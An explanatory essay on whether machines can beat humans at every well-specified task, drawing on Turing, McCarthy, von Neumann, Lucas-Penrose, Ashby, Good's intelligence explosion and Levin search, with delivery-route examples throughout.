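# Can machines outperform humans on every well-specified task, including by designing other machines?

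## What the claim says and what counts as a well-specified task

Machines have overtaken people at many precisely defined tasks, from multiplying large numbers to playing chess. Some scientists have concluded that a machine can do any task better than any person once someone states exactly what the task requires. The most ambitious version of this claim includes the task of designing machines. Critics mostly accept the examples but reply that much valuable work has no exact specification.

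In March 2016, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued briefly that machines will probably replace people in any well-defined task. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, treated the match as one case of this general rule.

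Littman argued that when two otherwise equal devices compete at one problem, the more streamlined one wins, and that people are far from streamlined because they are good at so many things. A handaxe digs up roots better than a bare hand but cannot grip a spear. A hoe digs better than a handaxe but cuts wood worse. Littman then kept the goal fixed and widened the range of allowed designs. By his figures, the deepest unaided swim is 331 feet. Fins, weights and inflatable bags bring the depth to 702 feet, and with unrestricted machinery people have reached the bottom of the sea, at 5.9 miles (the number fits nautical miles; in ordinary miles it is about 6.8). He saw the same pattern in mental work, where computers had stored 13 trillion digits of pi, against a human record of 70 thousand. He concluded that special-purpose hardware or software should beat the general human intellect wherever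 people can state a goal precisely.

The step about widening the range is close to a truth of logic, since the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any smaller set inside it. But it may be no better, and the argument works only if the larger set contains the smaller one. In the diving case it does, because the diver is inside the submersible. A contest between a person and a machine on its own is different, because it is not obvious that any possible machine can do what a brain does, though theorems about what machines can compute partly support the idea. The overhead step is weak because it assumes the devices are otherwise equal. A program with little overhead but a poor method loses to a brain with more overhead and a good method, as Go programs did for decades. Lower overhead is a reason to expect specialised machines to win once their methods are good enough,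 but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Littman also asked what would keep people valuable. He answered that human intelligence constantly redefines and extends itself, so that the rules, the measures of success and even the purposes change. He accepted that machines could outperform people at any fixed goal, and argued that people remain valuable because they change the goals. Whether such change limits automation is a separate dispute.

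The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer design, made an older and bolder claim. At a talk in Princeton in 1948, someone in the audience objected that a mere machine can't really think. Von Neumann asked to be told precisely which task machines couldn't do, and said that he could then "always make a machine which will do just that". The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who was at the talk, reported the exchange in *Probability Theory* (2003). The book was published 55 years after the talk and five years after Jaynes died (*Honesty in Inference*, American Scientist, 2004), and the exact wording of the remark depends on his recollection alone.

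Von Neumann promised a machine that will do the task, which is a weaker claim than that it will do the task better than people. The word "precisely" can also be read in two ways. The questioner might describe a procedure step by step, so that building the machine only requires translating the description. Jaynes read the remark roughly this way, writing that the only operations machines cannot perform in principle are those that we cannot describe in detail or that would never finish. Alternatively, the questioner might describe the result and leave the method open. Most people who want a machine built can recognise the result they want without knowing how to get it, and the claim is much more interesting if it covers them.

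### A test for solutions

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined the second reading precisely in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956. He called a problem well-defined if there is a test that anyone can apply to a proposed solution. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but it may either reject a wrong one or run forever. McCarthy treated the test as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which computes an output *f*(*n*) from a proposed answer *n*. Solving the problem means inverting this function by finding an *n* for which *f*(*n*) equals a required value *r*. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 plan for the meeting that gave the field its name, contains nearly the same definition.

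Planning a delivery route is an example of a well-specified task. A van must visit 20 addresses and return to the first, and the dispatcher wants the shortest route. The specification, which states the task's inputs, permitted actions and criterion of success, is brief. The inputs are the distances between the 190 pairs of addresses. The driver may visit the addresses in any order, once each, before returning to the start, and a route succeeds if no other permitted route is shorter. From a fixed starting address, the other 19 can be visited in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 × ... × 1). If every road is equally long in both directions, this counts each round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different trips, or about 6 × 10^16.

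Finding the shortest route is a well-specified task because the specification determines whether, or how well, any attempt succeeded. It also passes McCarthy's test, because a finite comparison with all the other routes will confirm that a route is the shortest. However, a computer that examined a billion routes a second would need almost two years to finish the comparison.

A task can therefore be well-specified without being checkable. A task is checkable if people or programs can score the result quickly and reliably in practice. In the delivery round, "find a route shorter than yesterday's" is checkable by hand, because measuring a proposed route takes 20 additions. Checking an answer to "find the shortest route" requires a proof that no shorter route exists, and that proof can take more work than finding the route. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998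 bars in South Korea* describes an extreme case, which William Cook and three colleagues solved between December 2024 and March 2025. It reports that they found the shortest tour about two months before they could prove it was the shortest.

They used two programs rather than listing every tour, since the number of tours in this case has more than 367,000 digits. One program found very good tours, and the other proved one of them optimal using the cutting-plane method, which begins by relaxing the rules. The traveller may split at a fork and send half of himself down each road, provided that the fractions arriving at each stop add up to one and so do the fractions leaving it. Every real tour also obeys these looser rules, so the length of the shortest split tour is a lower bound on the length of any real tour. The program then raises this bound by adding restrictions that all real tours satisfy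 but many split tours violate. When the bound equals the length of a tour already found, that tour is optimal. According to the same page, a newspaper's statement that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities is true only of a solver that checks every tour one by one.

McCarthy was a little inconsistent about how long a test may take. His definition requires only a finite test, but in a closing remark he excluded problems whose answers can be more or less satisfactory if there is no way to decide in a reasonable time whether an answer could be improved. The 81,998-stop tour was always well-defined under the definition, but under the remark it became so only when somebody devised a practical method of proof. Keeping "well-specified" and "checkable" as separate terms avoids this inconsistency.

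Suppose the owner of the vans says only "make our deliveries better". Better could mean shorter, more punctual, cheaper, or easier on the drivers, and no calculation can determine which the owner means. The request becomes less vague if the owner adds that every parcel must arrive by five o'clock and that there are three vans. A program can test any plan against those two conditions, but thousands of plans will pass, and the owner, who cares which one the firm adopts, has not said how to rank them. The problem is under-constrained, meaning that the stated requirements leave many acceptable answers and do not determine which is best. If the owner were content with any plan that passed, the same words would make a well-specified task. The difference is whether the statement captures everything people want from the answer.

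An open-ended problem has a goal, or a measure of success, that changes as the work proceeds. For example, a delivery firm might shorten its routes, find that customers would rather have evening deliveries, and start to judge itself by missed deliveries instead of miles. Each stage may be well-specified while it lasts. The program that finds the shortest routes is still correct after the change, but it no longer optimizes for the firm's goal. In such cases people often fall back on expert opinion, such as when an experienced dispatcher compares two plans and picks one. A judgement task is work that experts must score in this way because no automatic check captures its quality.

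### Three versions of the claim

"A machine can do it better" can mean that such a machine could exist, that people could build it at reasonable cost, or that other machines could build it. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find but gives little support to the other two.

McCarthy showed that a machine can, in principle, solve any problem that has a solution and a test for recognizing it, by trying every candidate answer in turn. Since the test may run forever on a wrong answer, the machine gives each candidate a limited number of steps and returns to it later with more. If there is no solution, the search never ends. McCarthy called the procedure extremely inefficient and compared it to seeking a proof by going through all possible English essays. Alan Turing also made a claim about possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he appealed to "theoretically possible"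 machines that would do something very close to thinking. For a single delivery round, the claim that some machine can solve the problem is almost empty, because a card with the shortest route printed on it counts as a machine that solves it instantly, and the whole difficulty is in finding that route.

Littman meant more than this. According to the Brown CS Blog's *Michael Littman Comments On Google’s AlphaGo Program In TechCrunch* (2016), he told the news site TechCrunch the week before his essay appeared that for any sufficiently well-defined computational challenge, "we can build a machine that can do better". Whether people can build such a machine depends on their knowledge and money, so the answer can change over time. William Cook's history of the route problem, *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman*, gives an example. In 1954 a team found the shortest tour through a city in each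 of the 48 states plus Washington, D.C., and could guarantee that it was the shortest. When the American public was later given a smaller puzzle with 33 cities, apparently nobody in the country produced a route with such a guarantee. The 1954 team almost certainly could have, but few other people had access to its method.

In both Littman's remark and von Neumann's, people do the building. The most ambitious version of the claim gives that work to machines too, through automated design, in which a machine proposes, tests and selects designs for other machines, programs or AI systems. The delivery firm would supply its specification, and a machine would come up with the cutting-plane method or something better. Design can itself be a well-specified task, such as "write the program that finds the shortest routes for these thousand lists of addresses in the least total time", and the general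 claim then covers it too. McCarthy had already sketched the idea. Instead of trying answers one by one, his machine would try programs that take the problem as input and compute an answer, testing each program first on easier problems with known solutions. He also saw the obstacle, which was that a blind search of this kind has no measure of partial success, so nothing shows when it is getting close. The approach made no use of facts about the world, and McCarthy wrote in 1982 that it had not seemed promising even at the time.

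### One machine or many

Littman argued that for every task some machine beats people, which is different from claiming that one machine beats people at every task. His case rests on devices or programs built for one job, and if overhead matters as much as he supposed, it counts against a single machine that does everything. McCarthy proved a similar point, that no machine can be as fast as every other machine on every problem. Some very simple machines only output one fixed guess, and no machine is faster when that guess is right.

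McCarthy compared machines with other machines, so his claim does not rule out one machine that beats people at everything. A general system could lose to a specialist on each task and still beat every human on all of them. It could also keep a library of specialised programs and choose among them, which would reduce its overhead to the computation needed to choose.

### What it means to outperform

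To outperform people is to do a task better, faster or more cheaply than a particular group of them, and the result can change with the group and the measure. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) describes a test much like the delivery round, in which people joined points on a screen and could not backtrack. On 20 randomly placed points, their routes were on average 4.1% longer than the shortest possible and took about 29 seconds. On another set of 20-point problems, designed by earlier researchers, their routes were 8.2% longer than the shortest and took about 40 seconds. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found an optimal tour of 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. The two tests differ in their details, but there is little doubt that a machine that can do this would also outperform these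 people on 20 points.

The machine is faster than every human solver. On quality, it beats the average solver by a few per cent, or about four kilometres on a 100-kilometre round. It may only tie with the best human solver, because a person may happen to draw the shortest route, which no machine can improve on. In that case, the machine adds a proof that the route is the shortest. Not every specialised program has done this well. Best recounts that in one of the earliest studies, from 1968, one person did better than a search algorithm designed for such problems.

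Where the outcome varies from one attempt to the next, as in games, "better" has to mean better on average. Littman put the strongest chess program at 3100 on the Elo scale, the usual system of chess ratings, and the strongest human at around 2900. For a 200-point gap, the Elo formula gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)), or about 0.76 points per game. The program is clearly the stronger player, though the human can still expect about 0.24 points per game. Littman described the program as winning roughly 76% of the time, but a draw counts as half a point, so the share of outright wins could be much lower.

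A machine that beats people on quality and speed can still lose on cost. A courier with four parcels has only 12 possible round trips and will usually see the best one at a glance, so a route-planning program with a monthly fee may never pay for itself. The comparison also depends on whether the people have tools. Littman's record dive was made by humans inside a machine, and a dispatcher with good software is much harder to outperform than one with a pencil.

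## What mathematics proves about machines and well-specified tasks

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) contains both the best mathematical support for the claim that machines can do every well-specified task and a clear counterexample to it. Turing described an abstract machine that can copy the work of a person calculating with pencil and paper. He then stated a precise question that no machine of this kind can answer in every case.

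### The universal machine

Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, which it reads one at a time. The state and the symbol on the current square together determine what the machine does next. It can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. His first example uses four states to print 0 and 1 alternately forever. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it just moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and goes back to the first.

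A table of such rules is a piece of text, so it can go on a tape too. Turing encoded each table as a whole number (47 digits long for the four-state example) and designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and prints whatever that machine would have printed. It writes out the other machine's situation after each step and then looks up the rule that applies next. Turing (1950) concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each computing job, because one digital computer can do them all with suitable programs.

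How much human work this covers depends on the Church-Turing thesis, the further claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs nothing beyond pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity from the person following it.

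Turing argued for the thesis by analyzing how a person calculates. The person can distinguish finitely many symbols, take in only a few at a glance, and be in finitely many relevant states of mind. In one version, he imagined someone who does a single step at each sitting and leaves a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the paper completely determine the next step, and a machine can follow the notes as well as a person can. Turing admitted that this was an appeal to intuition and not a proof. The more persuasive evidence may be that logicians have since defined effective calculation in several very different ways, and all the definitions pick out the same set of functions.

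If the thesis is true, von Neumann's promise holds for every task that people can describe as a step-by-step procedure. The thesis is much less help when people get results without following a procedure. An experienced dispatcher who simply sees a good route is using insight, which the definition of an effective method excludes. The thesis doesn't rule out a machine that could match the dispatcher, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the thesis is about what people can do by rote and sets no limit on machines in general.

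### The halting problem

A program either stops eventually or runs for ever. The halting problem is to determine which, for any program and any input. (Turing's own version asked whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever, and the proof is similar.)

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program stops on a given input. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop when given its own text. D loops for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

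The halting problem is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever. It is well-specified, since there is exactly one right answer for each program, but no program can solve it in every case. Programs therefore cannot do every well-specified task. This is consistent with McCarthy's result that a machine can solve any problem that has a solution and a test for recognising it, because the halting problem has no such test. Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no general test can confirm that a program runs for ever.

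The proof does not show that people are better at the problem. To outperform every program, people would have to answer correctly where programs can't, and there is no sign that they can in general. For example, a very short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and mathematicians worked on it for more than 250 years without determining whether the program stops.

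Turing did leave some room for ingenuity. He thought it possible that any given number of such answers could be worked out, but not by one uniform process, so an essentially new method would eventually be needed to find more. This fairly describes how mathematics advances. But his paper doesn't show that people have an endless supply of new methods, or that machines lack one.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

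The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can do something that no program can. He relied on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in this system". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true.

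Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to machines. A machine has only finitely many types of operation and starting assumptions, so someone could write them all down as a formal system. The truths of arithmetic that the machine can produce are the theorems of that system, and the system's Gödel formula is not among them. Yet a person looking at the system from outside can see that the formula is true, so Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. Adding the missing formula to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel formula.

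Even if all this is right, it does little to weaken Littman's claim about well-specified tasks, which allows a different machine for each task. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. If one machine cannot produce a formula, a second machine can. Lucas's argument would rule out a single machine that matches people at everything, but he called the question on which such a machine fails "rather niggling, even trivial", and he expected machines to do better than people in nearly all other respects.

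The most common of the many objections to the argument is that the Gödel formula is true only if the system is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model a person, that person must know that their own reasoning is consistent to know that the formula is true. Gödel's second theorem is usually taken to mean that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and drop contradictions once they notice them. He added that anyone who wants to think at all has to assume their own consistency. But an assumption can be unavoidable and still false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out.

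The same entry describes two other replies. Paul Benacerraf argued that the system behind human reasoning may be too complicated for anyone to write out, in which case nobody can construct its Gödel formula. C. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Turing (1950) had already remarked that people often give wrong answers too, and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once.

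The physicist Roger Penrose gave a revised argument in 1994. In it, a mathematician supposes that some formal system captures her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so the system is sound too, and it remains sound when she adds this supposition to it. She can then see that the Gödel formula of the enlarged system is true. The enlarged system can't prove this formula, although it is supposed to match her reasoning, so the supposition must be false. The philosopher David Chalmers thought that the weakest step was her claim to know that she is sound. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem gives some reason to agree with him, since it was published in 1879 and nobody refuted it until 1890.

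Krajewski (2020) argued in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that minds differ from machines. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

*Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) challenges the usual reading of the second theorem. The standard axioms for whole numbers cannot prove the single formula stating that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaced this formula with an infinite series of statements, one for each possible proof, each stating that that proof does not end in 0 = 1. He described a procedure that proves each statement from the axioms, and showed that the axioms can also verify that the procedure always works. He concluded that arithmetic can prove its own consistency and that the Lucas-Penrose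 argument therefore fails. This conclusion depends on accepting the series as the real meaning of "consistent". Artemov also conceded that a contrived procedure can pass the same formal test, so his case depends heavily on the informal argument behind the proof.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved a narrower result that needs no theory of the mind. In the simplest case, an AI system judges whether programs always stop. It may answer "don't know", but it never makes a false claim. Someone writes a program that asks the system whether that same program always stops. If the system answers "always stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. The system can't answer "always stops" without being wrong, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system can never give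 the right answer.

They also proved a version with a time limit. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people can easily prove does not stop within *T* steps, but the system must either run for nearly *T* steps or answer "don't know". They describe their result as a worst case and distinguish it from the Lucas-Penrose argument. They count a system as human-level only if it can solve every instance that a person can provably solve, so one contrived failure disqualifies it. The human advantage also comes entirely from assuming that the system is accurate, and a second program that made the same assumption could reach the same conclusion.

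### The lookup-table argument

The theorems about halting and unprovable formulas cover infinitely many questions, whereas most practical tasks have a limited number of possible inputs and answers. For each input, some answer is at least as good as all the others. A table listing a best answer for every input therefore exists, and no person can give better answers than a machine that looks them up in it. The card with one delivery route printed on it was the smallest such table. A table exists even for the halting problem if the programs are limited to, say, a thousand characters, though nobody knows how to fill it in.

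The philosopher David Boyer similarly argued against Lucas that a person's lifetime output is finite, so someone could program all of it into a machine. Lucas replied that what matters is everything a living person could still do, not just what they end up doing. A table with an entry for every situation the person might meet would partly answer him, but it would be enormously larger than a record of what the person actually does.

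The argument shows that a machine exists but gives no useful estimate of the resources it would need. Chess has roughly 10^44 legal positions. One byte is enough to record a move for each, because no position allows more than 218 moves. A one-terabyte drive holds 10^12 bytes, so the table would fill 10^32 drives. At 50 grams each, they would weigh more than twice as much as the Sun, and someone would still have to compute the moves. Yet an ordinary computer can beat the world champion. A short program can replace an immense table. Turing (1950) illustrated this with the computer then running at Manchester, which he estimated had about 10^50,000 possible states. Engineers had built it without listing them, which would have been impossible.

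### Computational hardness

Computer scientists call a problem hard when the computation needed to solve it grows very quickly with its size. One way to check whether a logical formula is always true is to list every case in a table, which takes about a million rows for 20 variables and about 10^30 for 100. Nobody knows a method that avoids such rapid growth for every formula, and most specialists believe that none exists. The same is true of finding the shortest delivery route. If the specialists are right, no machine will ever solve every case of some well-specified tasks with a reasonable amount of computation.

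This limits machines, but it doesn't favour people, who face the same growing number of cases and work through them much more slowly. People often find decent routes without checking every case, as they did in Best's experiments, but if they can state their shortcut as a procedure, a machine can follow it too. Hardness would give people a lasting advantage only if brains had fast methods that no machine could copy. Hardness results also usually describe the worst cases, and many large instances are manageable, such as the tour of 81,998 bars.

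David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, concern search, where someone tries options and learns the score of each. They state that if every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat an option do equally well on average after the same number of tries. For example, if three closed boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever two boxes a searcher opens, they find at least one prize in six of the eight.

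The theorems rule out a method that searches better than every other method regardless of the problem, but they apply to a person's way of searching as much as to a program's. Real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the length of a delivery round only a little, and both people and programs take advantage of this. A program that searches better than people on all such problems must do worse on some others, but these may be problems that nobody needs to solve, with scores that look like random noise. The theorems also compare methods by number of tries rather than by time, so a machine that opens boxes a million times faster than a person will still find a prize sooner.

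### The argument from brains

None of these results shows that machines can match people where people rely on skill and insight. The usual argument that they can starts from the brain. *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), a page by the research group AI Impacts, defines "superhuman" AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and are substantially better at some. The human population as a whole proves that this is possible, as long as we count only the labour of the person who does each task and not the upkeep of everyone else. A single brain isn't enough to prove it, because nobody can do every job as well as the best person at it.

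According to the page, brains are probably not the limit. They evolved under constraints that need not apply to machines, such as scarce energy and the need for a head small enough for birth. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run about two billion cycles in that time. These figures suggest room for improvement, but they compare the speed of components rather than performance on tasks.

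Something can be physically possible even if nobody can build it, and AI Impacts gives two examples. The water at Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement ten minutes ago, but nobody may ever be able to recreate it. A hash function scrambles data so thoroughly that finding an input that produces a given output is intractable, even though one may exist. AI Impacts argues that intelligence is probably not like this, partly because AI systems already do many of the same things as people. This is the least certain step in the argument, and it depends more on AI's record so far than on mathematics.

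The argument does not assume that the brain works like a Turing machine. Penrose thought that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce, but these would still be physical processes that engineers might learn to use. Lucas also accepted that people might one day build something complicated enough to answer its own Gödel question. He would have called it a mind rather than a machine, so that part of the dispute is about definitions.

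### Two exceptions

People do some tasks perfectly. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so a machine can at best equal that adult's results. According to AI Impacts, people also get most of the available value from tasks such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine may still be faster or cheaper, and it will make fewer slips than people who are tired or bored. Using one may not save time on very small tasks, because explaining one's lunch preferences to a machine can take longer than choosing lunch.

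Other tasks require a human performer by definition. A motorcycle can cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it can't win the Olympic final, because the rules only admit people. This makes it false that some machine can do every well-specified task better, but for a reason unrelated to ability. The requirement can be less obvious. Turing (1950) quoted Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and not by chance. A reader can't check this from the poem, so Jefferson was judging the writer as well as the writing. Similarly, someone who orders a hand-knitted jumper may only want good knitting, which a machine could supply, or may want something another person spent hours making.

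## Arguments that machines can design better machines

The oldest argument against machine designers is that a machine just carries out its maker's orders. Ada Lovelace made a version of it in the early 1840s in describing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If the same is true of every machine, any design a machine produces is the work of its programmer.

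Turing gave several replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought she had described the evidence available to her, not a limit on all machines. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later computer that learns. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. A programmer who knows every rule in a chess program can still lose to it, because knowing the rules does not mean knowing all their consequences. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already raised this possibility. Surprise alone proves little about design, though, since a faulty program can also be surprising.

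Turing's better reply was that machines could learn. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in written conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate the work would take 60 people 50 years. He proposed instead to write a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teach it. The experimenter would test how well this child machine learned, change it, and test it again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. The teacher would know little about what happened inside the machine. Turing also expected that machines would soon help write their own programs and modify them after observing the results.

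A program that learns in this way gains abilities that its author never wrote into it. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and in his own experiments he taught a machine only a few things. He also noted that if a pupil is taught only by reward and punishment, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

### Where the extra design comes from

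W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied self-regulating machines, asked in 1952 whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), he answered that it could if it used information from its own experience. The design of such a machine comes from both the person who built it and the environment it learned from.

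In the 1956 paper, Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting an answer from all the possible answers. Producing candidates is easy. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if we read their left and right turns as a code, spell out a simple trigonometric equation more than 100,000 times a second. This isn't mathematical ability, because the air produces false equations just as readily.

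Ashby measured selection in bits, where a choice between two equally likely options is one bit. Suppose someone chooses between two plumbers and asks a secretary to telephone the one chosen. That choice is a one-bit selection, but the secretary must then find one number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The small selection has set off a much larger one, just as a stoker who shovels coal sets off far more work than his muscles could do. Even if the extra selection came from whoever compiled the directory, the example supports Ashby, because he only needed it to come from somewhere other than the designer.

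Ashby had also built a small example, the Homeostat, which was a set of four electrical boxes that acted on one another, with four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. If they did not, the machine changed its internal settings according to a table of random numbers until they did. The table supplied about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would succeed.

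The obvious weakness of this method is the time it takes. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. There are 10^2000 combinations, too many to test at any speed. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which take about 28 hours at one per second. In the ideal case, where every test rules out half of the remaining combinations, fewer than 7,000 tests are enough. Ashby expected many practical problems to be closer to these easier cases, because parts of real systems are often independent and small changes usually have small effects. McCarthy had worried that a blind search through programs has no measure of partial success. Testing components separately provides one, but only for problems whose components can be tested that way.

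Ashby hoped to use such machines on social problems. He gave the example of finding an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and no family on less than £500 a year. A machine would stop searching at the first arrangement that met those conditions, even if people hated it for other reasons. It would be better than its designer at finding an answer, but would still depend on the designer to define a good one.

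### Von Neumann's threshold

Physical machines raise a similar difficulty, which von Neumann set out in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as the equipment to carry the description out, so its product ought to be simpler than itself. Von Neumann pointed out that nature contradicts this reasoning, since living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods evolution has produced complex organisms from simpler ones.

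He resolved the conflict by adapting Turing's universal machine. His imaginary machine sits in a reservoir of many floating parts, of about a dozen kinds. It has a constructor, which builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier, which duplicates instructions, and a controller. The controller has the constructor build a new machine, has the copier duplicate the instructions, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the constructor, copier and controller, the machine produces a complete replica. Because the copier duplicates the instructions, they don't have to describe themselves, which would lead to an infinite regress.

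The instructions can also describe another device, which the machine then builds along with each replica. A random change to that part of the instructions leaves the machine able to reproduce but changes what else it makes. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while machines above it can build ones as complex as themselves or more so.

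The lecture gave no figure for this level. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) later proved that a threshold exists, using a measure of an entity's capacity to produce others like itself. It also proved that this capacity falls from parent to offspring in most cases.

Von Neumann's construction removes a supposed barrier to machines designing better machines, but it leaves most of the design work undone. The constructor can build something larger than itself only if it receives larger instructions, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily a better one. Improvement would require changes to the instructions and some process that keeps the good changes. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann wanted self-reproducing machines that could also do useful tasks, and those tasks could become more complex as the machines evolved.

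In the same lecture, von Neumann gave a more careful version of the promise he made in Princeton. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of simplified neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann doubted that such descriptions are always practical. A description of what counts as a triangle gets longer as it allows for curved sides, gaps and shaded shapes with no outline. For visual likeness in general, he suspected that the simplest complete description might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. If so, engineers can't write the description first and build from it. Turing's child machine and Ashby's selector have an advantage here, because their makers only need to recognise success.

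### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to consist largely of artificial neural circuits and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement.

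Good's definition directly implies that the machine can design better machines, but it doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas the first such machine would probably be built by large groups of people working for years. To design its own successor at a useful speed, the machine has to outperform the whole group.

The gains might also shrink with each generation. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the fiftieth successor is more than 100 times as good as the original. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the total improvement never exceeds about 22%. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second. He did think it fairly probable that, if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could make it ultraintelligent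 for double the cost. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine of ordinary human ability would be pointless because people can already make human brains by having children.

Good began with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. The argument would work equally well for a specialist that surpassed people at designing machines and was useless at everything else. This brings it closer to Littman's claim about task-specific machines. Such a specialist may be hard to build, though, if designing machines well depends on knowing a lot about what they are for.

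### Searching through all programs

None of these arguments shows how a machine would find a better design. Some mathematicians have described search procedures that are certain to find a program for a problem if one exists, and have calculated how long the search takes. The best known, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, applies to problems in which a fast program can check any proposed answer.

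Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives the shorter ones more time. We write each program as a string of 0s and 1s, in a code where no program is the beginning of another. A program of *l* bits gets 2^−*l* of the running time, so four programs with the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. This code keeps the total from exceeding one. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it and stops if it is right.

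Suppose some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check. Its share of the time is 2^−*l*, so it finishes when the whole search has taken about 2^*l* × *t* steps. Nobody needs to know in advance which program it is. The search may stop sooner if another program finds an answer first.

A 50-bit program is only about as long as a six-letter word in ordinary computer text. If it takes 1,000 steps to run, the search needs about 2^50 × 1,000 steps, or 1.1 × 10^18, which takes about 36 years at a billion steps a second. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version for ordinary computers that runs the programs one after another and doubles the total time allowed in each round. This version could take up to 73 years in the same example. Each extra bit in the program doubles these times.

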